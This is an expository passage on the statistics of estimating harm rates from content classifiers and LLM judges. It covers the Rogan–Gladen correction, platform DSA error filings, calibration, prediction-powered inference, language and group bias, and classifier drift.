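An error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity removes almost two-thirds of the estimate here, while an error of ten points in recall barely changes it. This is because false flags make up three-quarters of the reported rate. The correction subtracts them, so a small error in the amount subtracted greatly changes what remains.

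A harm rate cannot be negative. A negative estimate means the classifier flagged fewer replies than the assumed false-positive rate would produce on harmless replies alone, so either the assumption is wrong or the sample was unusual. If a firm replaced the negative number with zero, it would be reporting that its chatbot gives no harmful replies, based on a bad estimate of the false-positive rate.

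Estimating specificity precisely enough takes a lot of human work. If lawyers check 10,000 harmless replies, they should find about 50 that the classifier wrongly flagged. Chance could make that number as low as 36 or as high as 64, which would put the corrected rate at roughly 0.37 or 0.03 percent. To bring the margin down to 0.05 percentage points either way, the lawyers would need to check about 120,000 harmless replies. If they instead labelled a random sample of all replies without the classifier, they would need about 31,000 for the same margin. For rare harms, correcting a classifier's count can therefore take more human work than measuring the rate without it, unless the firm can safely reuse its estimate of specificity for many months.

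Checking the flagged replies takes much less work. From 1,000 randomly chosen flags, the lawyers would find about 243 real breaches, which puts the classifier's correct flags at between 0.14 and 0.18 percent of all replies. That range is a floor for the true rate and requires no assumption about specificity. Estimating the full rate still requires an estimate of recall, which is hard to get because the 400 missed breaches are among 993,410 unflagged replies, about one in every 2,500. Sampling higher-scoring replies more heavily can make the missed breaches easier to find.

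### Precision does not travel

A firm can't take this shortcut with the precision a supplier advertises, because precision depends on how common harm is in the items tested. Suppliers often test on collections with many harmful examples. If half the items in a test were harmful, the chatbot company's classifier would have a precision of 99.4 percent. On the company's real traffic, with the same recall and specificity, its precision is 24 percent. After the engineers halve the number of breaches, precision drops to 14 percent, even though the classifier hasn't changed and the chatbot is safer.

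Recall and specificity depend on what the harmful and harmless items are like, though not directly on prevalence. If a supplier measures specificity on recipes and travel advice, a customer that runs a crime-fiction service should expect more false flags, because its harmless content is full of murders.

### When misses help a model pass

Tests made of difficult questions draw harmful answers much more often than ordinary traffic does, so missed harmful answers distort the reported rate more than false flags do. China's standard for generative AI requires at least 90 percent of sampled answers to be free of its listed risks. If a model gives harmful answers to 15 percent of the questions, a classifier that catches 60 percent of those answers and never flags a harmless one will report that 91 percent of all answers are safe. The model would pass, although it should fail because only 85 percent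 of its answers are safe.

With that classifier, any model with a true harm rate of up to 16.7 percent can be expected to pass. The result would vary slightly between draws of 1,000 questions, but the model in the example would pass nearly nine times out of ten.

The standard's separate human check would almost certainly catch this model, since careful reviewers would pass only about 850 of its 1,000 answers.

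A sensitive classifier can also cause a model that deserves to pass to fail. If 9 percent of a model's answers are harmful and the classifier has 90 percent recall and 97 percent specificity, it flags 10.8 percent of the answers, so the reported safe rate is 89.2 percent. The better model then fails while the worse one passes because their developers used different classifiers. A fixed pass mark without a minimum recall favors developers who use less sensitive classifiers.

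The Rogan–Gladen correction is much more stable when harm is this common. Applied to the first model's flag rate of 9 percent, it gives 15 percent. If the firm wrongly assumed a specificity of 99 percent instead of 100, the corrected rate would be 13.6 percent. An accurate recall estimate now matters more, since assuming 50 percent instead of 60 would raise the corrected rate to 18 percent.

### What eight platforms filed

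Few outsiders know a vendor classifier's recall or specificity, but the Digital Services Act makes large platforms publish some error figures. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall accuracy, precision and recall that eight social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The last column of the table below shows the share of violating items that these three figures would imply if they all described the same set of items. That share is an inference, which neither the platforms nor Trujillo and colleagues published.

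| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | 0% |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | 0% |
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | 145% |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
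| YouTube, advertisements | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 59% |

The European Commission now also lists newer reports, from August 2026, for several of the platforms, including Snapchat, X and YouTube.

Most of the figures look excellent, including the accuracy figures for systems that missed many violating items. Facebook reported perfect accuracy but a recall of 0.52, which means that its systems missed nearly half of the violating items. YouTube reported an accuracy of almost 99 percent, though its recall figure means that its systems caught 15 of every 10,000 violating items.

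To see where the last column comes from, write A for accuracy, P for precision, R for recall and π for prevalence. The share of items that a classifier gets wrong is 1 − A, and it consists of misses and false flags. The misses are (1 − R)π. The correct flags are Rπ, and each correct flag comes with (1 − P)/P false ones on average. Therefore

1 − A = π × [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

and so

π = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

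For YouTube's user content, this is 0.0108 / 0.9987, or about 1.1 percent. In a million items with these rates, about 10,800 would violate the rules. The classifiers would correctly flag 16 of them, and a program that flagged nothing would be just as accurate.

The implied prevalence is zero for Facebook and Instagram because they reported an accuracy of 1. Their other figures have only two meaningful decimal places, so they may have rounded up an accuracy just above 0.995. In that case, the implied prevalence could be as high as 1 percent for Facebook and 1.7 percent for Instagram.

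### Numbers that cannot describe one population

Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures together imply that 145 percent of items were violating, which is impossible, so they can't all describe the same items under the usual definitions. A classifier with 94 percent precision and 95 percent recall must be at least about 90 percent accurate on any set of items, even one where every item is either violating or wrongly flagged. Snapchat reported 84 percent accuracy, and rounding is too small to explain the difference.

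The figures for TikTok, X and Pinterest are possible only if they describe part of the content on those services. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says TikTok removed about 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 0.5 percent of uploads. If 96 percent of uploads broke the rules, TikTok would have removed about one violating video in 200. On Snapchat, violating content received 0.01 percent of views in the first half of 2024, according to Snap's *Transparency Report*. Views and uploads are different units, but that difference can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

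A likely explanation is that some platforms calculated their figures on content they had already decided was suspicious. The best clue comes from TikTok, which removed about 104 million violating uploads in the first half of 2026. Social Media Today reports that automation made 94.1 percent of those removals without human review. That share is close to the 93.8 percent recall that TikTok filed for the previous six months, so TikTok may have calculated recall as the share of its enforcement that automation carried out.

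The filed accuracy also fits this reading. Of every 1,000 violating items that TikTok acted on, automation handles 938 and people handle 62. For precision to be 97.6 percent, automation must also remove about 23 harmless items. It is then right about 938 of 1,023 items, or 91.7 percent, which matches the filed 91.8 percent to within rounding. This calculation counts neither the harmless videos that the classifier correctly ignored nor the violating videos that nobody found.

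If that is what TikTok did, its "recall" is the automated share of enforcement, not the share of harmful content that its classifiers catch. Like Meta's proactive rate, it would leave out everything the company missed, and TikTok could raise it by employing fewer moderators.

YouTube's near-zero recall is harder to explain. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against user content under its terms. If automated systems correctly made just 3 million of them, a recall of 0.0015 would mean that 2 billion violating items had appeared in six months. That is hard to believe for videos alone, but may be plausible if YouTube included comments. Its recall for advertisements is 0.9996, and such a large gap within one company seems more likely to come from a difference in what YouTube counted than from a real difference in detection.

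Averaging can also produce a combination of accuracy, precision and recall that no single classifier could have. For example, a platform might have two classifiers, each tested on 100 items. The first test contains only violating items, and the classifier catches 50 of them, so its accuracy is 50 percent, its precision 100 percent and its recall 50 percent. The second classifier flags all 100 of its items, of which 90 are violating, so its accuracy and precision are 90 percent and its recall is 100 percent. The simple averages are 70 percent accuracy, 95 percent precision and 75 percent recall, but a single classifier with that precision and recall would have an accuracy of at least 72 percent. A platform that averages over many systems, countries or types of content could easily report such figures without making an arithmetic mistake.

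The numerical fields in the European Commission's template require only accuracy, precision and recall, though a provider may add specificity, the false-positive rate or the accuracy of its human reviewers in the text field where it describes its method. If all three required figures described one clearly stated population, a regulator could calculate prevalence and specificity from them. A regulator can't do this with the figures as filed, or use them to rank platforms by recall, because X's 0.9865 may come from a set of posts that it had already singled out, while Facebook's 0.52 may come from a broader and harder set.

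The Commission's regulation also lets companies publish revised reports to fix errors or reflect a change of method, as long as they mark the version and keep the old one available. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) appeared on 1 April, about five weeks after the original, so anyone who uses Snapchat's figures needs to note which version they came from.

### Errors by language

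An overall error rate can hide large differences between languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that only four of the eight platforms filed the required breakdown by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, LinkedIn 22 and X seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube filed by country instead, and Pinterest filed neither breakdown. (Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves about LinkedIn, which they also describe in one passage as filing by country.)

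Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content, or can't because of the type of content, so it used country instead. Country is a poor substitute for language where people use several languages. Suppose 90 percent of the violating posts from Malta are in English and the rest are in Maltese, and a classifier catches 95 percent of the English posts but only 40 percent of the Maltese ones. Its overall recall for Malta is 89.5 percent, even though it misses most violations in Maltese.

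*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) found that Perspective API, a widely used classifier, rated German content as significantly more toxic than content in other languages. Comparing a text with its own translation is a good test because the meaning stays roughly the same, so most of any difference in score must come from the classifier. On average, a moderator who relied on Perspective's scores would act against four times more tweets and users in German than in English translation.

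Translation is an imperfect control because a translator or translation program can soften an insult. But the result held across various translations, topics and data sources, which makes softening a less likely explanation.

When harm is rare, a small drop in specificity can produce a large gap between the rates reported in two languages. If the chatbot company's classifier had a specificity of 97.5 percent in German instead of 99.5 percent, with everything else equal, the reported rate in German would be 2.66 percent, about four times the 0.659 percent in English, even though the true rate would be 0.2 percent in both. An engineer might regard the two-point difference as minor, but it would lead a German regulator to see a chatbot that seemed to break the law four times as often as it did in Ireland.

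The mix of languages then affects the overall rate. If a platform reports 0.5 percent for English posts and 2 percent for German ones, and German grows from a tenth to a fifth of all posts, the overall rate rises from 0.65 to 0.8 percent even though nobody has behaved any worse. A company would appear to have a growing problem with harmful content after expanding into Germany, and to have reduced it after leaving.

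### Errors by group

Error rates can also differ between groups of users, because a classifier may treat words that are common in one group's conversations as signs of abuse. For example, members of a minority might use a slur among themselves or quote one to complain about it.

Suppose a classifier's specificity is 95 percent for a minority group's posts and 99.5 percent for all others, while recall is 80 percent and the true rate is 0.2 percent for both. The reported rate is then 5.15 percent for the minority's posts and 0.659 percent for the rest. If the minority writes 2 percent of all posts, the overall reported rate is 0.75 percent, only about 0.09 percentage points higher than if specificity were 99.5 percent for everyone. A regulator who saw only the overall rate would have no reason to suspect that the classifier flags the minority's posts at nearly eight times the rate of other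 posts.

Low recall has the opposite effect. People who attack a particular group may use coded language that the classifier doesn't recognise. Suppose it catches 20 percent of the abuse against this group and 80 percent of the abuse against others, with a specificity of 99.5 percent for both. Even if abuse against the group is twice as common, at 0.4 percent of the relevant posts, its reported rate is only 0.58 percent, against 0.66 percent for the others, so the group that suffers more abuse appears safer.

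### Errors by tested model

When a grader has the same recall and specificity for two AI models, its errors narrow the gap between their reported rates but don't change their order, leaving chance aside. The order becomes unreliable when the grader's error rates differ between the models, which can happen because the models write in different styles. One model may give dangerous advice in polite, cautious prose that the grader tends to pass. Another may trigger false flags by quoting the user's request at length while refusing it.

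Two such models are each tested on 1,000 prompts. The grader's recall is 50 percent for Model A and 90 percent for Model B, and its specificity is 99 percent for A and 95 percent for B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Truly harmful answers | 100 | 60 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 50 | 54 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 9 | 47 |
| Total flagged | 59 | 101 |
| True harm rate | 10% | 6% |
| Reported harm rate | 5.9% | 10.1% |

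Model A gives more harmful answers than Model B, but its reported rate is little more than half as high. A larger test would not correct this. In the experiment with Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two graders ranked the models in opposite orders. Unless chance explains the reversal, unequal errors like these must have affected at least one grader.

The Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts a reported rate for the grader's measured errors. It gives the true rates, 10 percent for Model A and 6 percent for Model B, when the tester measures those errors separately for each model. If the tester instead pools the answers from both models, the grader's recall is 65 percent and its specificity is about 97 percent, and the correction gives 4.6 percent for Model A and 11.4 percent for Model B. These figures are further from the true rates than the uncorrected ones. Applying one correction to both models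 cannot restore the right order, because it widens the gap between their rates without changing which is higher.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. First, the quantities behind the rates must be comparable. They give the example of a medical study that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Even a statistically significant difference between those two would be worthless. Second, each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. The comparison of models A and B meets the first condition, since the tester wants to measure the same thing in both, but fails the second because of the grader.

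Red teamers often try an attack several times and count it as a success if the grader flags any one of the answers as harmful. Repeated attempts therefore increase the effect of the grader's false positives on the reported rate. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request, and the grader wrongly flags 5 percent of its refusals. With one attempt per prompt, the reported attack success rate is 5 percent. With 20 attempts, it rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, if the errors are independent. Errors on the same prompt probably tend to repeat, which would lower the figure, but the model could still look highly vulnerable, and much worse than a competitor's identical model tested with one attempt per prompt.

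For tests of this size, the tester can avoid most of these problems by having people label the answers. With 1,000 reliable human labels for each model, the estimated difference between A and B would be 4 percentage points, give or take about 2.4, which is enough to show that A is worse. Harmful answers are common enough in such tests for a few thousand labels to give a useful estimate, whereas the same number of answers from ordinary traffic might include only a handful of harmful ones.

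## Calibrating classifier scores against human labels

Flagging replies discards much of the information in a classifier's scores, because a reply that barely passes the threshold adds as much to the harm rate as one that scores 0.99. A firm could add up the scores instead, so that three replies scoring 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 would count as 1.2 harmful replies. This gives the right total only if the scores are calibrated, so that a score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance that the reply is harmful.

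*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) gives two reasons to doubt that a classifier's raw scores are accurate probabilities. Neural networks tend to produce overconfident scores, and people often use a classifier on material unlike its training data. Perspective API was trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, but researchers apply it to Reddit and YouTube. In one of the paper's simulations, 20 percent of the items were positive, but adding up the raw scores gave an estimate of almost 40 percent.

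Scores that were well calibrated in a test can also become badly calibrated when harm is rarer than it was in the test. Suppose half the items in a supplier's test are harmful, and 80 percent of the items that score 0.8 are harmful. A score of 0.8 is then four times as common among harmful items as among harmless ones. In the million-reply example, only one reply in 500 is a breach. If a score of 0.8 is still four times as common among breaches as among other replies, the odds that a reply with that score is a breach are 4 to 499, or a chance of about 0.8 percent.

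### Fitting a calibration curve

A calibration curve shows what share of the items at each score people would label harmful. To fit one, a firm draws a sample of scored items, has people label them and compares the labels with the scores.

The simplest method is binning. If people label 200 items that score between 0.8 and 0.9 and find 90 of them harmful, every item in that range gets a 45 percent probability of being harmful. Narrow bins need many labels, but widening them gives quite different items the same probability.

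Isotonic regression adds the rule that the curve cannot fall as the score rises. If 50 percent of the labelled items scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 were harmful, but only 45 percent of those in the next bin were, the curve would break this rule. If both bins held the same number of labelled items, isotonic regression would give both a probability of 47.5 percent.

Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

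probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

With *a* = 8 and *b* = −6 in the logistic curve, a score of 0.5 means a 12 percent chance of harm, 0.75 means 50 percent and 0.9 means 77 percent. Fitting two numbers takes fewer human labels than estimating a harm rate for each of ten bins, but the estimates will be wrong if the true curve has another shape.

On a social network, the calibration curve may well fall at the highest scores. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2021) report in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* that it often does. The network has already removed most of the obvious violations in that range, so the posts that remain are more often harmless. Isotonic regression would flatten this drop, and Platt scaling would miss it.

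### How well calibrated safety classifiers are

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine classifiers on 12 public datasets. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a classifier is in its verdicts and how often they are right. Suppose a classifier is 95 percent confident in 800 verdicts, of which 80 percent are right, and 60 percent confident in another 200, of which 55 percent are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error, weighted by the number of verdicts, is 13 points.

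Every classifier had an average error above 10 points, which Liu and colleagues consider poor. WildGuard had the lowest average error for users' prompts, at 14.4 points, and a classifier called MD-Judge had the lowest for chatbots' responses, at 11.4. Several classifiers were more than 90 percent confident in most of their verdicts.

A classifier can perform well and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts written to get around safety training, WildGuard scored 92.8 percent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but its calibration error was 34.9 points. The error also depended on which chatbot had written the response. For the original Llama Guard, it ranged from 10.5 points on responses from Llama 2 to 49.4 on responses from Solar. Using a single calibration curve could therefore bias comparisons between chatbots.

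Another experiment suggests a cause. Liu and colleagues replaced chatbots' responses with a single space, which can't be harmful, and ran Llama Guard 3 on the result. On average, it gave the blank response a 63 percent probability of being safe when the user's request was safe, but only 16 percent when the request was unsafe. The classifier was partly judging the request, which would also help to explain why some classifiers flag refusals.

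Adjusting the scores afterwards helped only a little. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, which can moderate extreme confidence without changing any verdict. It lowered the average error on responses for eight of the nine classifiers but raised it for MD-Judge, the best calibrated. None of the three adjustments Liu and colleagues tried brought any classifier's average error below 10 points.

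The study covers open models from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better. It leaves out commercial moderation services because their scores are not easily interpreted as probabilities. A firm that uses such a service can still fit a calibration curve, since it needs only the scores and some human labels.

### From one labelled month to the next

Human labels are expensive, so a firm may want to use one month's labels to interpret later months. Wu and Resnick's Calibrate-Extrapolate method does this in five steps:

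1. Run the classifier on everything from a base period and record how the scores are distributed.
2. Choose a sample for people to label. It can contain a larger share of high-scoring items than the full dataset.
3. Fit a calibration curve to the labels.
4. Use the curve to convert every score in the base period into a probability. The average is the estimated harm rate, and the probabilities also show how scores are distributed among harmful items and among harmless ones.
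5. Run the same classifier on a later period, and estimate the new harm rate by assuming that some relationship between scores and labels has stayed the same.

The last step can rest on either of two rival assumptions. The first is that the calibration curve is stable, so a given score means the same chance of harm as before. The second is that the score distributions for harmful and harmless items are each unchanged. If a firm only distinguishes high scores from the rest, the second assumption amounts to assuming that recall and specificity are unchanged.

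Suppose that 1 percent of items score high in the base month, and that 60 percent of those items and 0.1 percent of the rest are harmful. The next month, 2 percent of items score high.

| | Base month | Next month, stable curve | Next month, stable error rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Items that score high | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful share of high-scoring items | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Harmful share of other items | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.27% |
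| Harmful share of all items | 0.70% | 1.30% | 1.87% |

If the calibration curve is stable, the new rate is (2% × 60%) + (98% × 0.1%), or 1.30 percent. If the error rates are stable instead, the firm first calculates them from the base month, when 85.8 percent of harmful items and 0.40 percent of harmless ones scored high. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives (0.02 − 0.0040) / (0.858 − 0.0040), or 1.87 percent.

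Assuming a stable curve dampens changes in the scores, while assuming stable error rates amplifies them. If the share of high scores fell to 0.5 percent, the estimate would be 0.40 percent with a stable curve and 0.11 percent with stable error rates. If the share fell to 0.4 percent, the estimate would be 0.34 percent with a stable curve and slightly negative with stable error rates.

Wu and Resnick suggest thinking about causes when choosing whether to assume stable error rates or a stable calibration curve. A disease produces symptoms, so if more people fall ill, the sick should still look much like the sick of the month before, which supports assuming stable error rates. Readers find a comment toxic because of its words, which favours assuming a stable curve. But the curve can shift even if readers always react the same way to the same words. A classifier may give 0.7 to both veiled threats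 and football insults, and when a tournament brings more insults, a score of 0.7 no longer means the same chance of harm.

A firm can also check the assumptions by having people label a few new items. In the example, 100 high-scoring items from the second month should include about 60 harmful ones if the curve was stable, or about 80 if the error rates were stable. Finding 30 would cast doubt on both assumptions.

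A more accurate classifier reduces the error from a wrong assumption about what stays stable over time. In one later period of Wu and Resnick's simulations, the true rate was 60 percent. Wrongly assuming a stable calibration curve produced an estimate of 52.6 percent with a strong classifier and 23.9 percent with a weak one.

### Toxicity on three platforms

Wu and Resnick used the method to compare comments on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube in 2022. They took equal numbers of comments from each platform about each news story, so that a platform would not look worse just because it had more comments on the most heated stories. For the calibration, five US crowd workers labelled each of about 3,460 comments from August 2021, and the majority decided whether a comment was toxic.

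An estimated 12.93 percent of the comments on YouTube were toxic, compared with 9.39 percent on Twitter/X and 7.75 percent on Reddit. Perspective's raw scores would have given much higher figures. On all three platforms, people labelled fewer than half as toxic among the comments that scored 0.5, and a comment with that score was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on the other two.

The order of the platforms is uncertain because it depends on which assumption is used. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X appeared more toxic than Reddit if the calibration curve was assumed to be stable, but less toxic if the error rates were. The gap between the two sets of estimates was much larger than the sampling error. Wu and Resnick lean towards assuming a stable curve, partly because it gave steadier results when Perspective changed in May. The estimates cover only comments on political, economic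 and similar news, so they are not platform-wide toxicity rates.

### Why labelling only the flagged items is not enough

Moderators already review many flagged items, so labels for these items take little extra work to collect, but they can be used to estimate only precision. In the million-reply example, precision would be 24 percent whether the classifier had missed 400 breaches or 40,000, while recall would fall from 80 percent with 400 missed to less than 4 percent with 40,000.

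If lawyers also check a random sample of 10,000 unflagged replies and find four breaches, the best estimate is that the classifier missed about 400 in the month. Allowing for chance, the true number could be anywhere from about 110 to 1,020, so recall could be between 61 and 94 percent.

A firm can estimate the harm rate from a random sample of all items without estimating recall, but the sample has to be very large when harm is rare. The table shows how many labels a firm needs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful item, and how many it needs to estimate the rate to within 25 percent of its true value.

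| True harm rate | Labels to see at least one harmful item | Labels to estimate the rate within 25% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 550 |
| 1% | 300 | 6,100 |
| 0.2% | 1,500 | 31,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 615,000 |

At one minute per item, 31,000 labels would take about 510 hours, and 615,000 would take one person roughly five years of full-time work.

### Making 10,000 labels go further

A firm can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by using the classifier to choose the sample, as YouTube does. Wu and Resnick mention Neyman allocation, which divides the labels in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the labels within it. For the chatbot company with 10,000 labels, this means about 1,240 for flagged replies and 8,760 for unflagged ones. Unflagged replies still get most of the labels because they make up more than 99 percent of all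 replies, and a few missed breaches among them can change the estimate a lot.

Prediction-powered inference uses the classifier after the sampling instead. In its basic form, as set out by Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, it adds a correction to the classifier's rate:

estimated rate = classifier's rate on all items + (human rate − classifier's rate) on the labelled sample

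Suppose the lawyers label 10,000 randomly chosen replies and find 25 breaches, while the classifier flags 70 of the same replies. The classifier's rate is then 0.45 percentage points too high in the sample. The classifier flags 0.659 percent of the full million replies, so subtracting the excess gives an estimate of 0.209 percent. The lawyers' labels alone would have given 0.25 percent, which is further from the true rate of 0.2 percent.

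That improvement was lucky. The classifier is wrong about 0.54 percent of the replies, while only 0.2 percent are breaches, so the correction usually varies more from sample to sample than the lawyers' own count. A refinement called PPI++ reduces the problem by giving the classifier a weight, λ. It appears in Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, as

estimated rate = human rate in sample + λ × (classifier's rate on all items − classifier's rate in sample)

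A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 leaves the classifier out. The best weight here is about 0.24, which gives an estimate of 0.24 percent for the lawyers' sample.

| Use of 10,000 labels | Approximate 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Random sample, human labels only | ±0.088 |
| Random sample, basic prediction-powered inference | ±0.144 |
| Random sample, PPI++ with the best weight | ±0.079 |
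| Heavier sampling of flagged replies | ±0.045 |

For this chatbot, sampling flagged replies more heavily improves the estimate far more than correcting the rate afterwards. A simple random sample would need almost four times as many labels to be as precise. In practice, the margin of error under the heavier sampling would be somewhat asymmetric, because the unflagged sample would contain only three or four breaches. Correcting the rate with prediction-powered inference is more useful when the classifier agrees more closely with human labels.

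The labelled sample must also resemble the content the firm wants to measure. If half of a labelled test set were harmful, the chatbot company's classifier would flag 40.25 percent of it, so the correction would add 9.75 points to the classifier's rate on ordinary traffic. The resulting harm rate would be 10.4 percent, about fifty times the true rate. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction when prevalence differs between the labelled sample and the content being measured, because it remains accurate as long as recall and specificity are the same in both.

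### When a language model is the judge

Lee and colleagues studied language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect, but the same arithmetic applies to grading them as harmful or harmless. They combined the Rogan–Gladen correction with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the test results. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 human labels, this interval contained the true value about 95 percent of the time. The usual interval around the raw rate hardly ever did, except at a few true values.

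They also asked when a firm would do better to drop the judge and use its labels as a random sample. With many labels and a judge that is right equally often on both kinds of answer, a proportion *q* of the time, the judge helps only if the true rate *p* satisfies

p(1 − p) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

A judge that is right 90 percent of the time improves on human labels alone only if the true rate is between 17 and 83 percent. For a judge that is right 99 percent of the time, the rate must be above about 1 percent, so human labels alone would be better for a chatbot that breaks the law in 0.2 percent of its replies. These thresholds apply when a firm uses the labels for only one estimate. A firm that can safely reuse them for later months gets more value from the judge.

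Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found none accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

Reusing labels is riskier when comparing models. Fiedler tested this with exam questions, measuring a judge's quality as recall plus specificity minus one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on another's. In biology, it scored 0.18 and 0.53. One comparison used a single calibration for both models and ranked the better model as worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the correct order. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by this quality measure, so differences in the judge's accuracy between models have a larger effect when the judge is weak.

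Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model and reporting the difference. This requires some of the labels that a shared calibration was supposed to save. PPI++ was more stable in Fiedler's simulations because it uses separate labels for each model.

### An upper bound for very rare violations

Torabi and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, designed a method for a large social network that gets about 1,000 human labels a day for each of its policies. Some violations are so rare that a day's labels contain none, so the method pools labels over 30 days, which gives about 30,000 per policy. It doesn't use a longer window because that could hide sudden rises. The method covers the posts left after the network has removed the most obvious violations.

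For rare violations, the network gives regulators an upper bound on the rate instead of a best estimate. The older way to calculate this bound was bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the labelled items and measures how the rate varies across them. If none of the labelled items is a violation, none of the new samples contains one, so the upper bound is zero.

The simpler of Torabi and colleagues' two methods avoids this by adding imaginary data. With five score ranges, for example, it adds a fifth of a violating item and a fifth of a harmless one to each range. It then calculates the likely violation rate in each range, weights the ranges by their share of all content, and sets an upper bound that the true overall rate has a 97.5 percent chance of not exceeding. A range with 1,000 labels and no violations would get an upper bound of about 0.11 percent.

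Torabi and colleagues tested the method on real distributions of scores with simulated labels. For a policy with a true rate of 0.03 percent, the bound was too low about as rarely as intended with more than 20,000 labels, while bootstrapping set it too low more often. At 30,000 labels, the full interval was still about 0.04 percentage points wide, more than the rate itself. For another policy with a rate of 0.26 percent and a more uneven calibration curve, 30,000 labels were too few for any method. The new methods needed 50,000, and bootstrapping needed at least 100,000.

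An upper bound is a sensible number to give a regulator because a company with too few labels has to report a higher figure. But it is a poor measure of progress because it will usually fall if the company doubles its labelling budget, even when users see just as many violations.

### When there is no single right label

All these methods treat the human label as the truth, though people disagree about harm. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that one person may also consider two labels equally reasonable. A comment can be toxic on one reading of the instructions and acceptable on another, but most labelling tasks make the rater choose one.

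Forcing raters to choose one label loses information. An even split between "toxic" and "not toxic" can occur because raters hold firm, opposite views, or because they all find both answers acceptable and pick one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people rate, nobody can recover the raters' full views from such labels unless the task tells raters how to handle unclear cases, for example by offering a "maybe" option.

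As an alternative to forced choice, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* proposes letting both people and language models select every label they consider reasonable. This can change which judge looks best. On a toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first of eight judges under forced choice and Mistral Small seventh. When raters could select both labels, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30 percent less consistent with people's. The paper's final version covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and finds that the usual approach can select a judge that performs up to 31 percent worse than the one the new method selects.

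A harm rate can show uncertainty in the human labels as a range. Suppose lawyers label 10,000 replies and find 20 clear breaches and 30 that they could reasonably decide either way. The rate is 0.2 percent if none of the unclear replies count and 0.5 percent if all of them do. If the lawyers had to label every reply as a breach or not, a calibration curve fitted to their labels would give a single figure in this range, which would depend on how they happened to decide the unclear replies.

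Guerdan and colleagues argue that the people who use the ratings should decide how to treat unclear cases. For a compliance metric, that could be the regulator, who might count these cases as breaches when the aim is to protect children and leave them out when the figure could lead to a fine. People can also dispute the definition behind the labels. In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) tested one definition of a harm in six workshops with 23 participants, who mostly agreed with it but found gaps and unclear boundaries.

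## What happens when the classifier changes

A firm can reuse one month's human labels only while its classifier stays the same. Vendors retrain their classifiers, often for good reasons, and don't always announce it. After an update, a reported harm rate can rise or fall even if users see the same content.

### Why a rate moves

A rate can change because people really encounter more or less harm. It can also change for three other reasons:

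- The vendor updates the classifier, so the same text gets a different score.
- The content changes. People adopt new slang or coded insults, and the same classifier makes more mistakes or different ones.
- The policy behind the labels changes, as when YouTube tightened its gambling rules and its violative view rate rose slightly.

Updates to a classifier and changes in the content it reviews both cause classifier drift, a change in the classifier's verdicts or error rates over time. A new policy instead changes the standard that the verdicts should match. When a language model classifies content by a written policy, editing the policy changes both the standard and the verdicts.

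A firm that keeps old texts and their human labels can tell these causes apart.

| Check | Likely cause if the result has changed |
|---|---|
| Run the current classifier on last year's texts | An update to the classifier |
| Have reviewers relabel last year's texts under the current policy | A new policy, or reviewers who apply it differently |
| Compare the classifier with human labels on new texts | Changed content, if neither of the other checks shows a change |

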